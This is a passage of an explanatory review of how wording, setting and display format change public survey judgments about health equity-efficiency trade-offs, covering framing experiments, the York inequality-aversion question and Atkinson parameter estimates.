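# How presentation changes public judgments about trade-offs between groups

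## What is a presentation effect, and how are judgments about trade-offs between groups measured?

Public decisions often divide benefits and harms between groups, and the option with the largest total benefit does not always spread it most evenly. Economists call a choice between a larger total and a more even spread an equity-efficiency trade-off. Researchers use surveys to find out how the public would make these choices. People's answers depend partly on the outcomes at stake and partly on the survey's wording, its layout and the kind of answer it allows.

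Suppose the health service in England has a fixed sum to spend on reminding people to take a bowel cancer screening test. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, compared two uses of the money. A reminder to everybody yields 4,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, each equal to a year of life in full health) per 100,000 people. A reminder for people on the lowest incomes yields 3,850, but it narrows the gap in health between rich and poor. Whether the narrower gap is worth 150 QALYs is a value judgment that medical evidence cannot settle, and a public body that makes it on other people's behalf has good reason to ask them. Cookson, Ali and colleagues (2018) argue in *E‐learning and health inequality aversion* that policymakers need to know how strongly the public dislikes health inequality, not just that it does.

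AI developers face the same kind of choice, such as between a model that makes the fewest errors overall and one that spreads its errors evenly across groups of users. Some also ask the public how their systems should behave.

A presentation effect is a change in stated judgments that comes from the wording, the display or the form of the answer rather than from any change in the outcomes at stake. Much of the research concerns equivalence framing, which means describing the same outcome in two logically equal ways. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) recounts an example from 1941. When a pollster asked Americans whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, 62 per cent said "no", but only 46 per cent said "yes" when the question was whether to forbid them. Not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it, so the gap violates the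 invariance principle in decision theory, which holds that equivalent descriptions of a situation should lead to the same decision.

Emphasis framing draws attention to different true aspects of one issue. A leaflet on the targeted reminder could emphasize the 150 lost QALYs or the narrower gap between rich and poor. If readers of the two leaflets answer differently, it is harder to call them inconsistent, because each has responded to a real consideration. Both kinds of framing differ from a change in the facts. If only half the people in a survey learn how long the poor live in good health, the two halves may sensibly give different answers because they have different information. In practice it can be hard to tell a new description from a new fact, and the best-known framing experiment has prompted this dispute.

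### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. In one problem, students imagined a disease that would probably kill 600 Americans. One group of 152 students chose between Programme A, which would save 200 people, and Programme B, which had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the sure option, A. Another 155 students read the same story but chose between Programme C, under which 400 people would die, and Programme D, under which there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the sure option, C, although A and C have the same outcome.

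Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people value risky outcomes. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The word "saved" encourages readers to start from 600 deaths and see each survivor as a gain, while "die" encourages them to start from no deaths and see each death as a loss. Each further gain or loss also matters less than the one before. Saving 600 lives therefore feels less than three times as good as saving 200, which makes the sure rescue attractive. Similarly, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, which makes the gamble attractive.

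The problem is evidence that wording can reverse a choice about lives. It is only indirect evidence about judgments of equality, because it is about risk and nobody in it is richer or sicker than anyone else.

Later researchers have mostly reproduced the effect, but at a smaller size. Klein and colleagues reran 13 psychological experiments in 36 samples totaling 6,344 participants, and ten effects replicated consistently, including the disease problem. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts, lists a 2021 experiment in which Otterbring and colleagues found the effect with both real and hypothetical diseases.

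Gaines (2025), *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, is a clear exception. In autumn 2020, the study gave 1,000 Americans a COVID version of the problem that put them in charge of a state's pandemic policy. The gap between the "saved" and "die" wordings was about five percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. This result was unusual for 2020. None of 11 other estimates from that year matched the original gap, but most were at least as large as the estimate from the 36 samples. Respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID showed a gap of about 20 points. There were too few of them for a firm conclusion, but this is weak evidence against the idea that a real pandemic made people think harder and so resist the wording. The new wording may also have reduced the gap, because the "saved" version referred to 200 "of those 600 people", which made it more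 obvious that the other 400 would die.

Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996), in *An information processing view of framing effects*, suspected that many readers who learn that 200 of 600 people will be saved do not understand that the other 400 will die, because the story never explains why saving some people means losing others. They gave 320 students eight problems about lives or property in danger, and half the students read versions that gave a reason. In the disease story, for example, there was enough medicine to cure 200 patients, and sharing it among all 600 would leave a one-third chance that the smaller dose worked for everybody. Without such a reason, 64 per cent chose the sure option when the outcomes were described as gains, and 36 per cent when they were described as losses. With a reason, the figures were 48 and 46 per cent.

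The psychologist David Mandel raised a related doubt, that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Joe and Leif (2013) tested that idea in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, and found that the effect persisted with precise wording. Vague numbers therefore don't explain the effect, but Jou and colleagues' result still counts against the simplest interpretation of it. Two logically equivalent descriptions can still give readers different ideas of the situation.

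### The York two-group question

To measure judgments about equality, a researcher needs a question in which greater equality requires giving something up. Health economists have developed such a question over about two decades, and the version that Cookson and colleagues used in York is typical. The researchers first tell respondents that people in the richest fifth of England's population live on average 74 years in full health, while people in the poorest fifth live 62. Each group contains about ten million people. Respondents then choose between two health programmes seven times.

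Programme A always adds 7 healthy years for the richest fifth and 3 for the poorest. Programme B always adds 3 years for the richest fifth, but its benefit to the poorest falls by one year per pair, from 8 in the first to 2 in the last. For each pair, respondents choose A, choose B or call them equally good. The procedure is a form of matching, in which people adjust a quantity until two options seem equally good. Here the quantity changes from pair to pair instead, and the researcher looks for the point at which a person switches from B to A.

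Each step changes how B's total health gain compares with A's. In the first pair, B gives more years in total (11 against A's 10) and a smaller gap between the groups. In the second pair, the totals are equal. From the third pair onwards, B narrows the gap but gives fewer years of health in total than A. By the sixth pair, the poorest fifth gain 3 years under either programme, and B differs only in that the rich gain less. In the seventh pair, both groups do worse under B than under A.

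Where people switch reveals, at least on paper, what principle they follow:

- Health maximisers care only about the total. They call the programmes equal in the second pair and choose A from then on.
- Weighted prioritarians give extra weight to the poorest fifth but still count gains to the richest. They switch somewhere between the second pair and the sixth.
- Maximin respondents look only at the worst-off group, so they are indifferent in the sixth pair, where that group gains the same either way.
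- Extreme egalitarians still choose B in the sixth pair, and some of them in the seventh.

A few people are not on this list because they choose A at the start, when B offers at least as much total health. Researchers label them pro-rich.

The extreme egalitarian answers amount to levelling down, which means reducing inequality by making the better off worse off without helping the worse off. Such answers are common with this kind of question. In two Spanish studies that Cookson and colleagues cite, more than half of respondents accepted less health for both groups. Here, though, both programmes add years to people's current lifespans, so a vote for B withholds a benefit without taking anything away. Cookson and colleagues suggest that fewer people might level down if the question left out current lifespans, because B would then look more like harm.

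### From a switching point to a number

Inequality aversion is the willingness to give up some total benefit to make its division more equal. To express it as one number, health economists borrow a formula that Anthony Atkinson devised in 1970 for incomes. For two groups of equal size, with h standing for healthy years, it scores a state of affairs as

W = [(h_rich)^(1−ε) + (h_poor)^(1−ε)] / (1−ε)

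where ε is the Atkinson parameter (at ε = 1, logarithms take the place of the powers). When ε is zero the formula simply adds up the years. As ε rises, a year for the group with worse health counts for more, and as it approaches infinity only the worst-off group counts.

If someone chooses programme B when it gives the poorest fifth 5 years, but chooses A when B gives them 4, researchers place the point of indifference halfway, at 4.5 years. At that point, A would leave the two groups with 81 and 65 healthy years, and B would leave them with 77 and 66.5. These two outcomes are equally good when the parameter is 5.36. Each is then as good as one in which everybody has about 70.7 healthy years, even though the plain averages are 73 under A and 71.75 under B.

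The parameter also implies a weight for small gains. A small gain in health is worth h^(−ε) to a group with h years, so its value to the poorest fifth relative to the richest is (74/62)^ε. When ε is 5.4, this is about 2.6, so a person with that parameter would rather give one extra healthy year to the poorest fifth than two to the richest.

Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, list the parameter and the weight for every switching point. A selection:

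| Gain to the poorest fifth under B at indifference (years) | Category | Total years given up | Atkinson parameter | Weight on the poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Health maximiser | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | Weighted prioritarian | 1 | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| 5 | Weighted prioritarian | 2 | 3.86 | 1.98 |
| 4.5 | Weighted prioritarian | 2.5 | 5.36 | 2.58 |
| 4 | Weighted prioritarian | 3 | 7.43 | 3.72 |
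| 3.5 | Weighted prioritarian | 3.5 | 10.95 | 6.94 |
| 3 | Maximin | 4 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Below 3 | Extreme egalitarian | More than 4 | None | None |

The scale is very uneven. Moving from 6 years to 5 raises the weight by about half, while moving from 4 to 3.5 nearly doubles it. Extreme egalitarians have no parameter, because the formula never ranks less health for everyone above more, whatever the value of ε. For these reasons, researchers report the median respondent rather than the mean. Published figures do not always match the table. Cookson and colleagues report a median parameter of 5.4 with a switching point of 5 years, for which the Dutch calculation gives 3.86.

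These numbers can change decisions. In the screening example, the targeted reminder becomes the better choice once the parameter passes 8. The English survey by Robson and colleagues produced a median of 10.95, which favours the targeted reminder. Cookson and colleagues obtained medians of 5.4 and 10.9 from two halves of one small York sample. One half used an interactive spreadsheet, and the other used a paper form after watching an explanatory video. Because the two medians fall on either side of 8, they would lead the health service to opposite choices.

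### How far published estimates differ

McNamara, Holmes and colleagues (2019), in *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, gathered 15 British studies. Eight found aversion to inequality in lifetime health, two found none and five gave mixed results. Parameters ran from 1 to 28.9, and the implied weights from 1 to 166. (The bottom of the range stands for no aversion, which is zero on the scale used above.)

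The figure of 166 is somewhat suspect, because a parameter fitted to a narrow gap in life expectancy can produce enormous weights when applied to a wider one. The people in that study considered life expectancies of 73 and 78 years, where the 28.9 parameter implies a weight of about 7. The figure of 166 comes from applying the same parameter to lifespans of 62 and 74 years.

Even so, the findings do disagree. One postal survey in Leicester asked whether a poor person with a life expectancy of 70 should have priority for treatment over a rich person with a life expectancy of 85. Only 8 per cent said yes, and the rest wanted equal treatment. Studies that gave the groups no social labels also tended to find weaker aversion than studies of rich and poor, but most of them also used different methods, so the effect of the label is hard to separate from the effect of the method.

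Comparisons are safer among surveys that share the seven-pair design:

| Survey | Usable answers | Healthy years at the start | Median switching point | Median parameter | Weight | Share averse to inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, Robson and colleagues | 244 | 74 and 62 | 3.5 | 10.95 | 6.95 | 82% |
| United States, Slejko and colleagues | 1,290 | 69 and 59 | 3.5 | 12.12 | 6.7 | 88% |
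| United States, Shimamoto and colleagues | 440 | 72 and 58 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 66% |
| Netherlands, Robson and colleagues | 472 | 74 and 62 | 4.5 | 5.36 | 2.58 | 88% |

The American rows come from *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States* (Slejko, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) and *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026). The median person switched at the same place in both of these surveys and in the English one, but the three parameters differ because the researchers started from different lifespans. The median person in the Dutch survey gave a different answer.

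The two American surveys differ widely in how individual responses were distributed around the medians. Slejko and colleagues required participants to pass questions on reading a bar graph, watch a tutorial and answer practice questions correctly before starting. Shimamoto and colleagues, who used a short video but no such tests, found that 33 per cent of respondents were pro-rich and 41 per cent strictly egalitarian, with only 21 per cent weighted prioritarians in between. They suggest that Americans may be polarised on the subject, or that some respondents may have clicked the same programme every time to get through the survey.

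The Dutch study gives the second explanation some support. Robson and colleagues let everyone finish and graded the quality of the responses afterwards, by graph reading, comprehension, speed and consistency. Only 26 per cent of the lowest-quality respondents gave answers that fitted a category in both rounds of the questionnaire, compared with 86 per cent of the highest-quality respondents. From the lowest-quality group to the highest, the share choosing B in all seven pairs fell from 19.8 to 4.9 per cent, and the share choosing A in all seven fell from 18.3 to 1.1 per cent. But older, poorer and less educated people were less likely to pass the screening. The researchers reweighted the remaining sample by age, sex and education, though reweighting cannot recover the opinions of the people who were excluded.

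Few researchers have directly tested how much of the variation comes from the questionnaire. Chechulina, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Validity, Reliability, and Framing Effects in Equity-Efficiency Trade-Off Studies*, found 115 health studies of such trade-offs and no standard instrument among them. Ten of the studies examined framing or other cognitive effects, and five of those found no significant effect.

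### Recording a judgment or helping to form one

Cookson and colleagues describe two responses to levelling-down answers. The economists Ignacio Abásolo and Aki Tsuchiya treated the answers as people's true preferences and designed new welfare functions in which, past a certain degree of inequality, more health can make society worse off. Cookson and colleagues instead suspected that the questionnaire was producing the answers. Faced with an abstract and unfamiliar problem, some people may treat equality as a sacred value, one they refuse to weigh against anything else, and never consider total health.

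The disagreement stems from a more basic one about what a survey does. On one view, people already hold a judgment about how to trade total health against equality, a questionnaire records it well or badly, and presentation effects are measurement errors. Tversky and Kahneman's comparison fits this view. As a traveller moves, one mountain can seem to become taller than another, though each has a definite height. On the rival view, which psychologists call constructed preferences, people often have no such judgment until someone asks. Hardly anyone has had to decide how many healthy years for the rich are worth one for the poor, so people work out an answer on the spot from what the question presents. A different question can therefore produce a different answer without either being a mistake.

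There is evidence both that these choices reflect people's values and that they depend on the format of the question. The Dutch respondents who gave up more total health also rated reducing health inequality as more important in a separate question, which would be odd if the format alone explained their choices. Evidence for the effect of format comes from a vote in the Citizens Council of NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. McNamara and colleagues report that 60 per cent of the council's members wanted to focus resources on the most disadvantaged, while 83 per cent agreed that resources should go where they would have the greatest impact on the whole population. If the same members answered both questions, at least two in five supported both positions.

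Both accounts are probably partly right. Someone can care sincerely about people who die young and poor without having in mind how much extra weight to give them, and the results of the seven-pair surveys agree much more on the direction of the public's concern than on its strength. The accounts differ on what better questions can achieve. If people already hold a definite judgment, clearer wording and fuller explanation should bring estimates closer together, whereas if they form one while answering, a clearer question may be just another influence on the result.

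## Do wording and setting change which division people prefer?

Researchers test how much presentation shapes judgments about fair division by giving people the same choice in different words or stories. Some experiments change only the description, while others also give people new facts, such as which disease a programme treats or why some people die younger.

### Covering everybody

In *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996) asked prospective jurors, medical ethicists and experts on medical decisions to choose between two ways of screening a low-risk population for colon cancer. A fixed budget could pay for a less effective test for everybody or a more effective test for half the population, and the more effective test would save more lives in total. Fifty-six per cent of the jurors, 53 per cent of the ethicists and 41 per cent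 of the experts chose the less effective test for everybody.

Far fewer people chose the weaker test in a later study, when it no longer reached everybody, although the earlier result looks like a strong preference for equality over efficiency. *Preference for Equity As a Framing Effect* (Ubel, Baron and Asch, 2001) examined this difference in two studies, with a sample of 615 jurors in Philadelphia. Each juror considered several pairs of tests for people on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers varied the share of enrollees each test could reach, the number of lives it would save, whether the enrollees lived in the same state, and the order of the scenarios. Jurors favoured the wider coverage more strongly when it included the whole population than when it included only half.

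It is debatable whether this is a presentation effect. A programme that reaches everybody differs in fact from one that reaches half, because nobody has to go without. Someone could reasonably care about that and care much less whether coverage is 50 per cent or 25. But what counts as everybody depends on which population the question is about. A test for every Medicaid enrollee in Pennsylvania covers the whole population if the question is about Pennsylvania, and a small part of it if the question is about the United States. Chechulina and colleagues report two results from the 2001 experiments that concern for people who miss out does not explain: preferences changed even when different descriptions applied to an identical scenario, and they also changed with the order of the scenarios.

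Bartels (2006) describes a similar attraction in policies that reduce risk, where people can care a lot about solving a problem completely even if the absolute improvement is small. A survey writer could therefore make the public look more egalitarian by asking about a population that the wider programme covers in full.

### Receiving and going without

*Attribute framing affects the perceived fairness of health care allocation principles* (Gamliel and Peer, 2010) avoided this ambiguity by describing the same allocation in two ways. In its heart-transplant story, 50 patients need a new heart to survive, but the hospital expects only 25 hearts. Some participants rated the fairness of rules for choosing the 25 patients who would receive a heart, and others rated logically equivalent rules for choosing the 25 who would not. For example, giving hearts to the 25 patients in greatest need is the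 same as withholding them from the 25 in least need.

In the first experiment, 210 students each read about heart transplants, lung transplants or an AIDS vaccine. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). Each pair of numbers lists the "receive" version first and the "not receive" version second.

| Who gets priority | Heart transplants | Lung transplants | AIDS vaccine |
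|---|---|---|---|
| Patients least responsible for their condition | 3.63 / 2.97 | 4.02 / 2.74 | 4.30 / 3.23 |
| Patients in greatest need | 6.23 / 5.50 | 5.86 / 4.87 | 5.17 / 4.37 |
| Patients who have waited longest | 5.03 / 4.00 | 5.48 / 4.33 | 3.50 / 2.93 |
| Winners of a random draw | 4.03 / 3.87 | 4.70 / 4.48 | 4.43 / 4.87 |

Students rated rules based on responsibility, need and waiting time as fairer when the rules decided who would receive treatment, by a little over half a standard deviation on average. Ratings of the random draw hardly changed. As a result, the order of the rules differed between versions in two of the three stories. In the other version, the random draw overtook waiting time for lungs, and it overtook need for the vaccine to become the fairest rule. A survey that used only one version could not detect such changes in rank, though with only 30 to 46 students per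 version, these could be due to chance.

A second experiment gave weaker results. Each of 230 students judged only one rule, so that they would not compare it with others, and rated it on ten statements instead of one. The "receive" wording again made waiting time seem fairer for both hearts and the vaccine, and it made responsibility seem fairer for hearts but not for the vaccine. The random draw again showed no significant change. But when Gamliel and Peer analysed all the rules together, neither the overall effect of wording nor the difference in its effect between rules was significant. The evidence that judgments of the random draw are resistant to wording therefore comes mainly from the first experiment.

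Gamliel and Peer suggest that talk of receiving treatment evokes pleasant associations that make the rule seem fairer. A random draw does not specify which patients will get the hearts, so people may find the outcome harder to picture, and the wording then has less influence.

Experiments on other kinds of choice have found similar effects. In *Framing the Default* (2024), 74.9 per cent of participants picked the cheaper medication when asked to choose one, compared with 58.4 per cent when asked to reject one. *When Do People Prefer Carrots to Sticks?* (Evers, Inbar and colleagues, 2016) reports seven sets of studies in which the wording of equivalent policies strongly affected whether people accepted them. For policies on desirable voluntary behaviour, people preferred wording that presented the policy as an advantage. This matters for choices between groups because one group's advantage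 is often another's disadvantage. If non-smokers pay less for insurance than smokers, an insurer can call the difference a discount for non-smokers or a surcharge on smokers.

Not everyone agrees that such shifts are irrational. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015) disputes that rational people must always treat logically equivalent descriptions alike. One reason for doubt is that a speaker's choice of words can convey information. If a hospital announces which patients will not get a heart, listeners may infer that it expects objections. But Gamliel and Peer assigned the wordings at random in this experiment, so any such hint would have been false.

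### Years, hours and person-years

Unlike these experiments, *How robust are value judgements of health inequality aversion?* (Ali, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2017) asked people to weigh total health against a gap in health between rich and poor. It used a five-pair version of the York question, in which one programme gives more health in total and the other gives relatively more to the poorest fifth of the population. The researchers paid 52 people to attend events in York, where facilitators introduced the questionnaire, small groups discussed it and everybody could change their answers. Another 83 people completed most of the same questionnaire online without payment.

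The researchers paid particular attention to extreme answers, meaning maximin and levelling down, which put no value on extra health for the richest fifth.

Surveys of this kind usually offer people several extra years of healthy life, far more than most real policies achieve. A scheme to promote bowel cancer screening in poor areas might raise average life expectancy by only a few hours, because most people never get the disease and a few gain many years. Ali and colleagues therefore repeated the question with hours in place of years. They expected less concern about inequality, reasoning that people may see a tiny reduction in a gap as worthless but still value a small gain in total health.

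They then described the small gains as totals for each group of ten million people. A gain of 7,000 years of healthy life across ten million people is about six hours each, although the per-person version used seven hours to keep the ratio between the groups the same. They expected the totals to prompt more concern about inequality, because thousands of years sound more worthwhile than a few hours.

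| Change to the question | Change in extreme answers, discussion group (percentage points) | Change in extreme answers, online group (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| From years to hours per person | −9.2 | −2.5 |
| From hours per person to totals for the group | +9.9 | −0.1 |
| From an abstract programme to bowel cancer screening | −18.6 | Not asked |

The first two changes made little difference. None of the four shifts in the share of extreme answers was statistically significant, and the discussion group's two shifts roughly cancelled each other out.

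Only the change from hours to totals is close to a pure test of wording. Replacing years with hours changes the outcomes at stake, because it makes the benefit thousands of times smaller. Even so, people with settled views should have answered both versions in nearly the same way. Someone with an Atkinson parameter of 10.95, the median in the earlier English survey, would be indifferent between the programmes when the second gives the poorest fifth 3.5 years in one version, or about 3.6 hours in the other. The formula compares the two groups' gains, and that comparison hardly changes when all the gains shrink in proportion.

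A consistent person would therefore give stable answers like these, but so might someone who was not thinking about the amounts at all. People saw all the versions in one sitting, in a fixed order, with the same digits each time (7 years and 3 years, 7 hours and 3 hours, 7,000 and 3,000 person-years). Some may have repeated the answers they gave a few minutes before. A study that gave each version to different people could rule this out.

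### From an abstract programme to a real one

The discussion group's last question kept the numbers from the version with group totals but replaced the unnamed programmes with letters about bowel cancer screening. Participants first heard a presentation about lower screening take-up among people with low incomes. They then chose between sending everybody an impersonal reminder, which would benefit the richest fifth more, and sending people in deprived areas personal letters endorsed by a doctor, which would benefit the poorest fifth more.

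Extreme answers were 18.6 percentage points less common in the screening version than in the abstract version, a difference of about ten of the 52 people. The share who gave no priority to the poor was 11.6 points higher. In the abstract version, the median respondent levelled down, which implies no usable weight for policy. In the screening version, the median answer implied that a health gain for the poorest fifth was worth 6.8 times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth. Because the sample was so small, the plausible range for that weight starts at 3.7 and has no upper limit.

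The strength of this evidence depends on the statistical test. The fall in the share of extreme answers has a p-value of 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. When the researchers instead ranked every answer from least to most egalitarian and looked at how each person's own answer changed, the p-value was 0.001. The second test makes better use of the data because it also counts people who moved only part of the way. The screening question always came last, so practice could have contributed to the change, but Ali and colleagues found no consistent trend across the earlier questions that would suggest this.

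Besides changing the wording, the screening story told people what the programme did and how part of the gap arose. Ali and colleagues suggest that it may have made people think about personal responsibility, since a reminder letter tries to change what individuals do rather than the conditions they live in. If so, the story gave people a reason, absent from the abstract question, to care less about the gap. Whether it is a good reason is a moral question.

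### The cause of the gap

In *When is health inequality acceptable?*, Bridger, Tufte-Hewett and colleagues tested whether the cause of a health gap affects how people judge it. They showed people in Britain and the United States a graph of life expectancy, with a gap of 15 years between the longest-lived and shortest-lived 1 per cent. Each person then read that the differences were mainly due to one factor, chosen at random from income, education, social class, neighbourhood, lifestyle choices and genetics, and rated how acceptable the differences were from 0 to 100. The first study had 602 participants. The second had 719 and added a version that gave no cause.

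In both studies, people found the gap least acceptable when it came from income, education, class or neighbourhood, and most acceptable when it came from lifestyle or genetics. Ratings fell in between when no cause was stated. The cause explained about a quarter of the variation in acceptability ratings, which is a lot for a difference of a word or two. It had less influence on whether people wanted action, explaining about 6 per cent of the variation in how much priority they gave to addressing the gap in the first study and about 10 per cent in support for doing something in the second. On average, people in the first study rated even a genetic gap closer to "a very high priority" than to no priority at all.

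Changing the stated cause changes the facts people are judging, so these results do not show that people are inconsistent. They do show that judgments depend heavily on a detail that a questionnaire may mention only in passing and can easily get wrong. Bridger and colleagues told participants afterwards that no single factor drives differences in life expectancy.

Personal responsibility cannot fully explain the pattern, because people found a genetic gap about as acceptable as one that came from lifestyle, even though nobody chooses their genes. Their other answers suggest that beliefs about what society can change matter. People accepted a gap more readily when they thought it was inevitable or biological, and less readily when they attributed it to culture, social roles or childhood experiences.

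The experiments also help to show whether social labels themselves matter, which was hard to tell from earlier British research because the methods differed. Bridger and colleagues changed only the stated cause of a gap, and participants found the same gap less acceptable when a social cause was named than when no cause was given. However, participants did not have to give anything up, and someone can call a gap unacceptable but still be unwilling to sacrifice total health to narrow it.

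### Real choices and confused answers

In *Public preferences to trade-off gains in total health for health equality*, Comerford, Tufte-Hewett and Bridger (2023) had another explanation for why a real setting reduces extreme answers. They suspected that abstract questions confuse people. In a well-known logic puzzle, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule about letters and numbers. Most do far better at the same puzzle when the cards stand for drinkers in a bar and the rule is about the legal drinking age.

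In March 2022, the researchers gave 495 people in the United States and Britain five choices similar to the York question, with gains of between one and about two years of life. They randomly assigned people to read about either unnamed health programmes or programmes for distributing scarce COVID-19 medication. In the final choice, one programme gave both the rich and the poor less than the other did. Of the people who read about unnamed programmes, 36.2 per cent chose this programme, compared with 26.4 per cent of those who read about COVID-19 medication.

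The fall of about ten points is smaller than the one among the 52 people in York, but the evidence for it is stronger because the researchers assigned the versions at random and had many more participants. The two versions put the same years at stake but gave participants different information. Before choosing, only the COVID group read that treatments were extremely scarce, that the state of Utah gave priority to patients at higher risk, and that a person's income predicts the risk of dying from COVID. The fact about income, at least, seems unlikely to have caused the fall, since it is a reason to favour the poor more.

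Confusion affected some of the results. About 30 per cent of people contradicted themselves, for example by favouring the rich when equality required a small sacrifice and the poor when it required a large one. Of these people, 63.9 per cent levelled down, compared with 17.5 per cent of everyone else. This casts doubt on many levelling-down answers, including those in earlier surveys.

It is less clear that the COVID story reduced the confusion. Contradictory answers were about as common in that version as in the abstract one, although they should have been rarer if the familiar setting had helped people to think. The researchers had also expected people who no longer levelled down to become weighted prioritarians, who favour the poor but still value gains to the rich. That group did not grow significantly, and neither did any other. Those people seem instead to have spread across all the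 remaining categories, including the one that always favours the rich. Why the story changed some people's answers remains uncertain.

In the same experiment, a change in wording alone did not significantly change the answers. Half of the participants were asked "which would you choose?" and half were asked "which would you wish to see chosen?" The first question makes respondents responsible for the decision, while the second asks only what they hope somebody else will decide. Earlier surveys had used the two questions as if they were interchangeable.

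### Online and in person

Fourth, Ali and colleagues compared people who answered online with those who came to the discussion events. Extreme answers were less common online by 17.3 percentage points for the question about years, 10.6 points for hours and 20.7 points for group totals. Only the difference for group totals was statistically significant. On all three questions, the median person online was a weighted prioritarian, while the median person at the events gave an extreme answer.

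Participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups could have differed from the start. One group was paid £30 or £70 to attend an event, while the online group responded to publicity on social media, in a local magazine and on a university website. Political views, at least, do not explain the gap, because the online group was more in favour of redistributing income and yet gave less extreme answers.

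If the setting was responsible, it could have worked in two ways. Ali and colleagues suggest that people in company may put on their "Sunday best" and sound more egalitarian than they are, in which case the online answers are closer to what people really think. But the discussion may also have given people time and arguments that led them to care more about the gap, in which case the answers from the events are better considered. The questions were the same in both settings, but the discussion could have introduced new considerations, so even here it is hard to say that only the presentation changed.

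Other comparisons between computers and interviews have had mixed results. Chechulina and colleagues describe a study in which 95 prospective jurors in Philadelphia made similar trade-offs on a computer and in a face-to-face interview. Ali and colleagues cite an experiment on how people value different states of health, in which those who used a computer gave more extreme answers than those who were interviewed.

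### What the wider literature supports

Chechulina and colleagues reviewed 115 trade-off studies, ten of which tested for framing or other cognitive effects. Five of the ten found no significant effects, but on a closer look the ten studies do not support the conclusion that wording matters about half the time.

Ali and colleagues' study is one of the five, even though it found a clear difference between the abstract and screening versions. The other four mostly tested something narrower than the wording of a trade-off:

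- A survey of 2,500 people in Britain asked about groups of either 100 or 1,000 patients, and the size of the group made no significant difference to how people weighted health gains at different ages.
- A Spanish survey of 1,211 people found no significant difference between asking the questions in random order and asking them in a gradual sequence.
- An Australian study of 66 people found no effect of question order, but its discussions were meant to eliminate such effects.
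- A Dutch study relied on a pilot with 20 students to rule out effects of its labels and descriptions.

Three of the remaining studies, all from Peter Ubel and using jurors in Pennsylvania, found that framing changed people's choices. They include the 2001 experiments on coverage. In Ubel (1999), subtle changes of wording significantly reduced the priority that 479 jurors gave to severely ill patients, although many still favoured them. One change explicitly offered an even split, which added an option as well as altering the wording. In the third study, 169 prospective jurors deciding how to allocate livers to children relied more on each patient's chances when the question described individuals than when it described groups.

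The last two of the ten studies fit neither side. In Cookson and colleagues' experiment with teaching materials, a new minority gave non-egalitarian answers, but most people remained averse to inequality. A British study used focus groups to choose its wording but did not measure the effect of that wording.

These studies suggest that some features of a questionnaire, such as the order of the pairs, can change without much effect on the answers, and that a concern for equality often persists even when other changes do affect the answers. In the York experiment, the median person favoured the poorest fifth in every version. But counting significant results can mislead. The 17.3-point gap between the online and discussion groups in that experiment was not statistically significant, so a sample of that size could easily miss an effect large enough to matter for policy.

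The count also cannot show how often wording changes the result in general, because researchers did not choose the ten tests as a representative sample of possible changes. The ten tests do not include Gamliel and Peer's experiments, and Chechulina and colleagues treat the COVID comparison as a test of validity, not framing. The other 105 studies did not examine framing, so they do not show whether different wording would have changed their estimates.

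## Do charts and icons change how people divide resources?

Anyone designing a display for a question about fair division has to choose the format, such as sentences, bars or rows of small human figures, and the quantity, meaning which numbers to show. Suppose a charity gives $1,500 to a programme for three children and $1,500 to a programme for 12. The designer can show the totals, which look equal, or the amounts per child, which look unequal at $500 in the small programme and $125 in the large one. This is a case of equivalence framing, because anyone who knows how many children there are can work out the amounts per child from the totals.

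In the experiments so far, the choice of quantity has mattered more than the choice of format, though several of the effects are weak.

### Two programmes for children

In three online experiments, Verma, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Resource Allocation Tools to Promote Fair Allocation*, varied whether people saw only text or also icons of children and coins, and whether amounts were shown per group or per person. Participants read about a charity with two programmes for poor children, Alpha and Zefa, and moved a slider to split a fixed sum between them. The amounts on the screen changed as the slider moved. The per-group version showed each programme's total, with icons of the children in one cluster and the coins in another. The per-person version showed the amount for each child, with each child's icon next to that child's coins.

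In the first experiment, 239 people divided $3,000 between Alpha, which had 3 children, and Zefa, which had 12. Every child gets the same amount, $200, when Alpha receives $600 and Zefa $2,400. The researchers call this split fair and all others unfair. They sort the unfair splits into four kinds, and the table gives an example of each.

| Amount to Zefa | Each child in Alpha | Each child in Zefa | Researchers' label |
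|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | $600 | $100 | Minority-skewed |
| $1,500 | $500 | $125 | Naive |
| $2,000 | $333 | $167 | Mixed |
| $2,400 | $200 | $200 | Fair |
| $2,700 | $100 | $225 | Majority-skewed |

Forty per cent of the people who saw only text with programme totals gave every child the same amount, compared with about 80 per cent of those who saw text and icons showing per-person amounts. These two groups differed in both the format and the quantity shown, so the researchers also compared the versions one change at a time. Adding icons to text made no clear difference to the average allocation. Showing amounts per person brought the average closer to $2,400, but the evidence was reasonable only among people who also saw icons.

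The average was a poor measure because it could hide unequal splits. If one person gives Zefa $1,800 and another gives it $3,000, their average is $2,400, the equal split, although neither treated the children equally. When Verma and colleagues counted how many people chose the equal split, the advantage of the per-person display was clearer. They had not planned this analysis, so they ran a second experiment, with 244 people, to check it.

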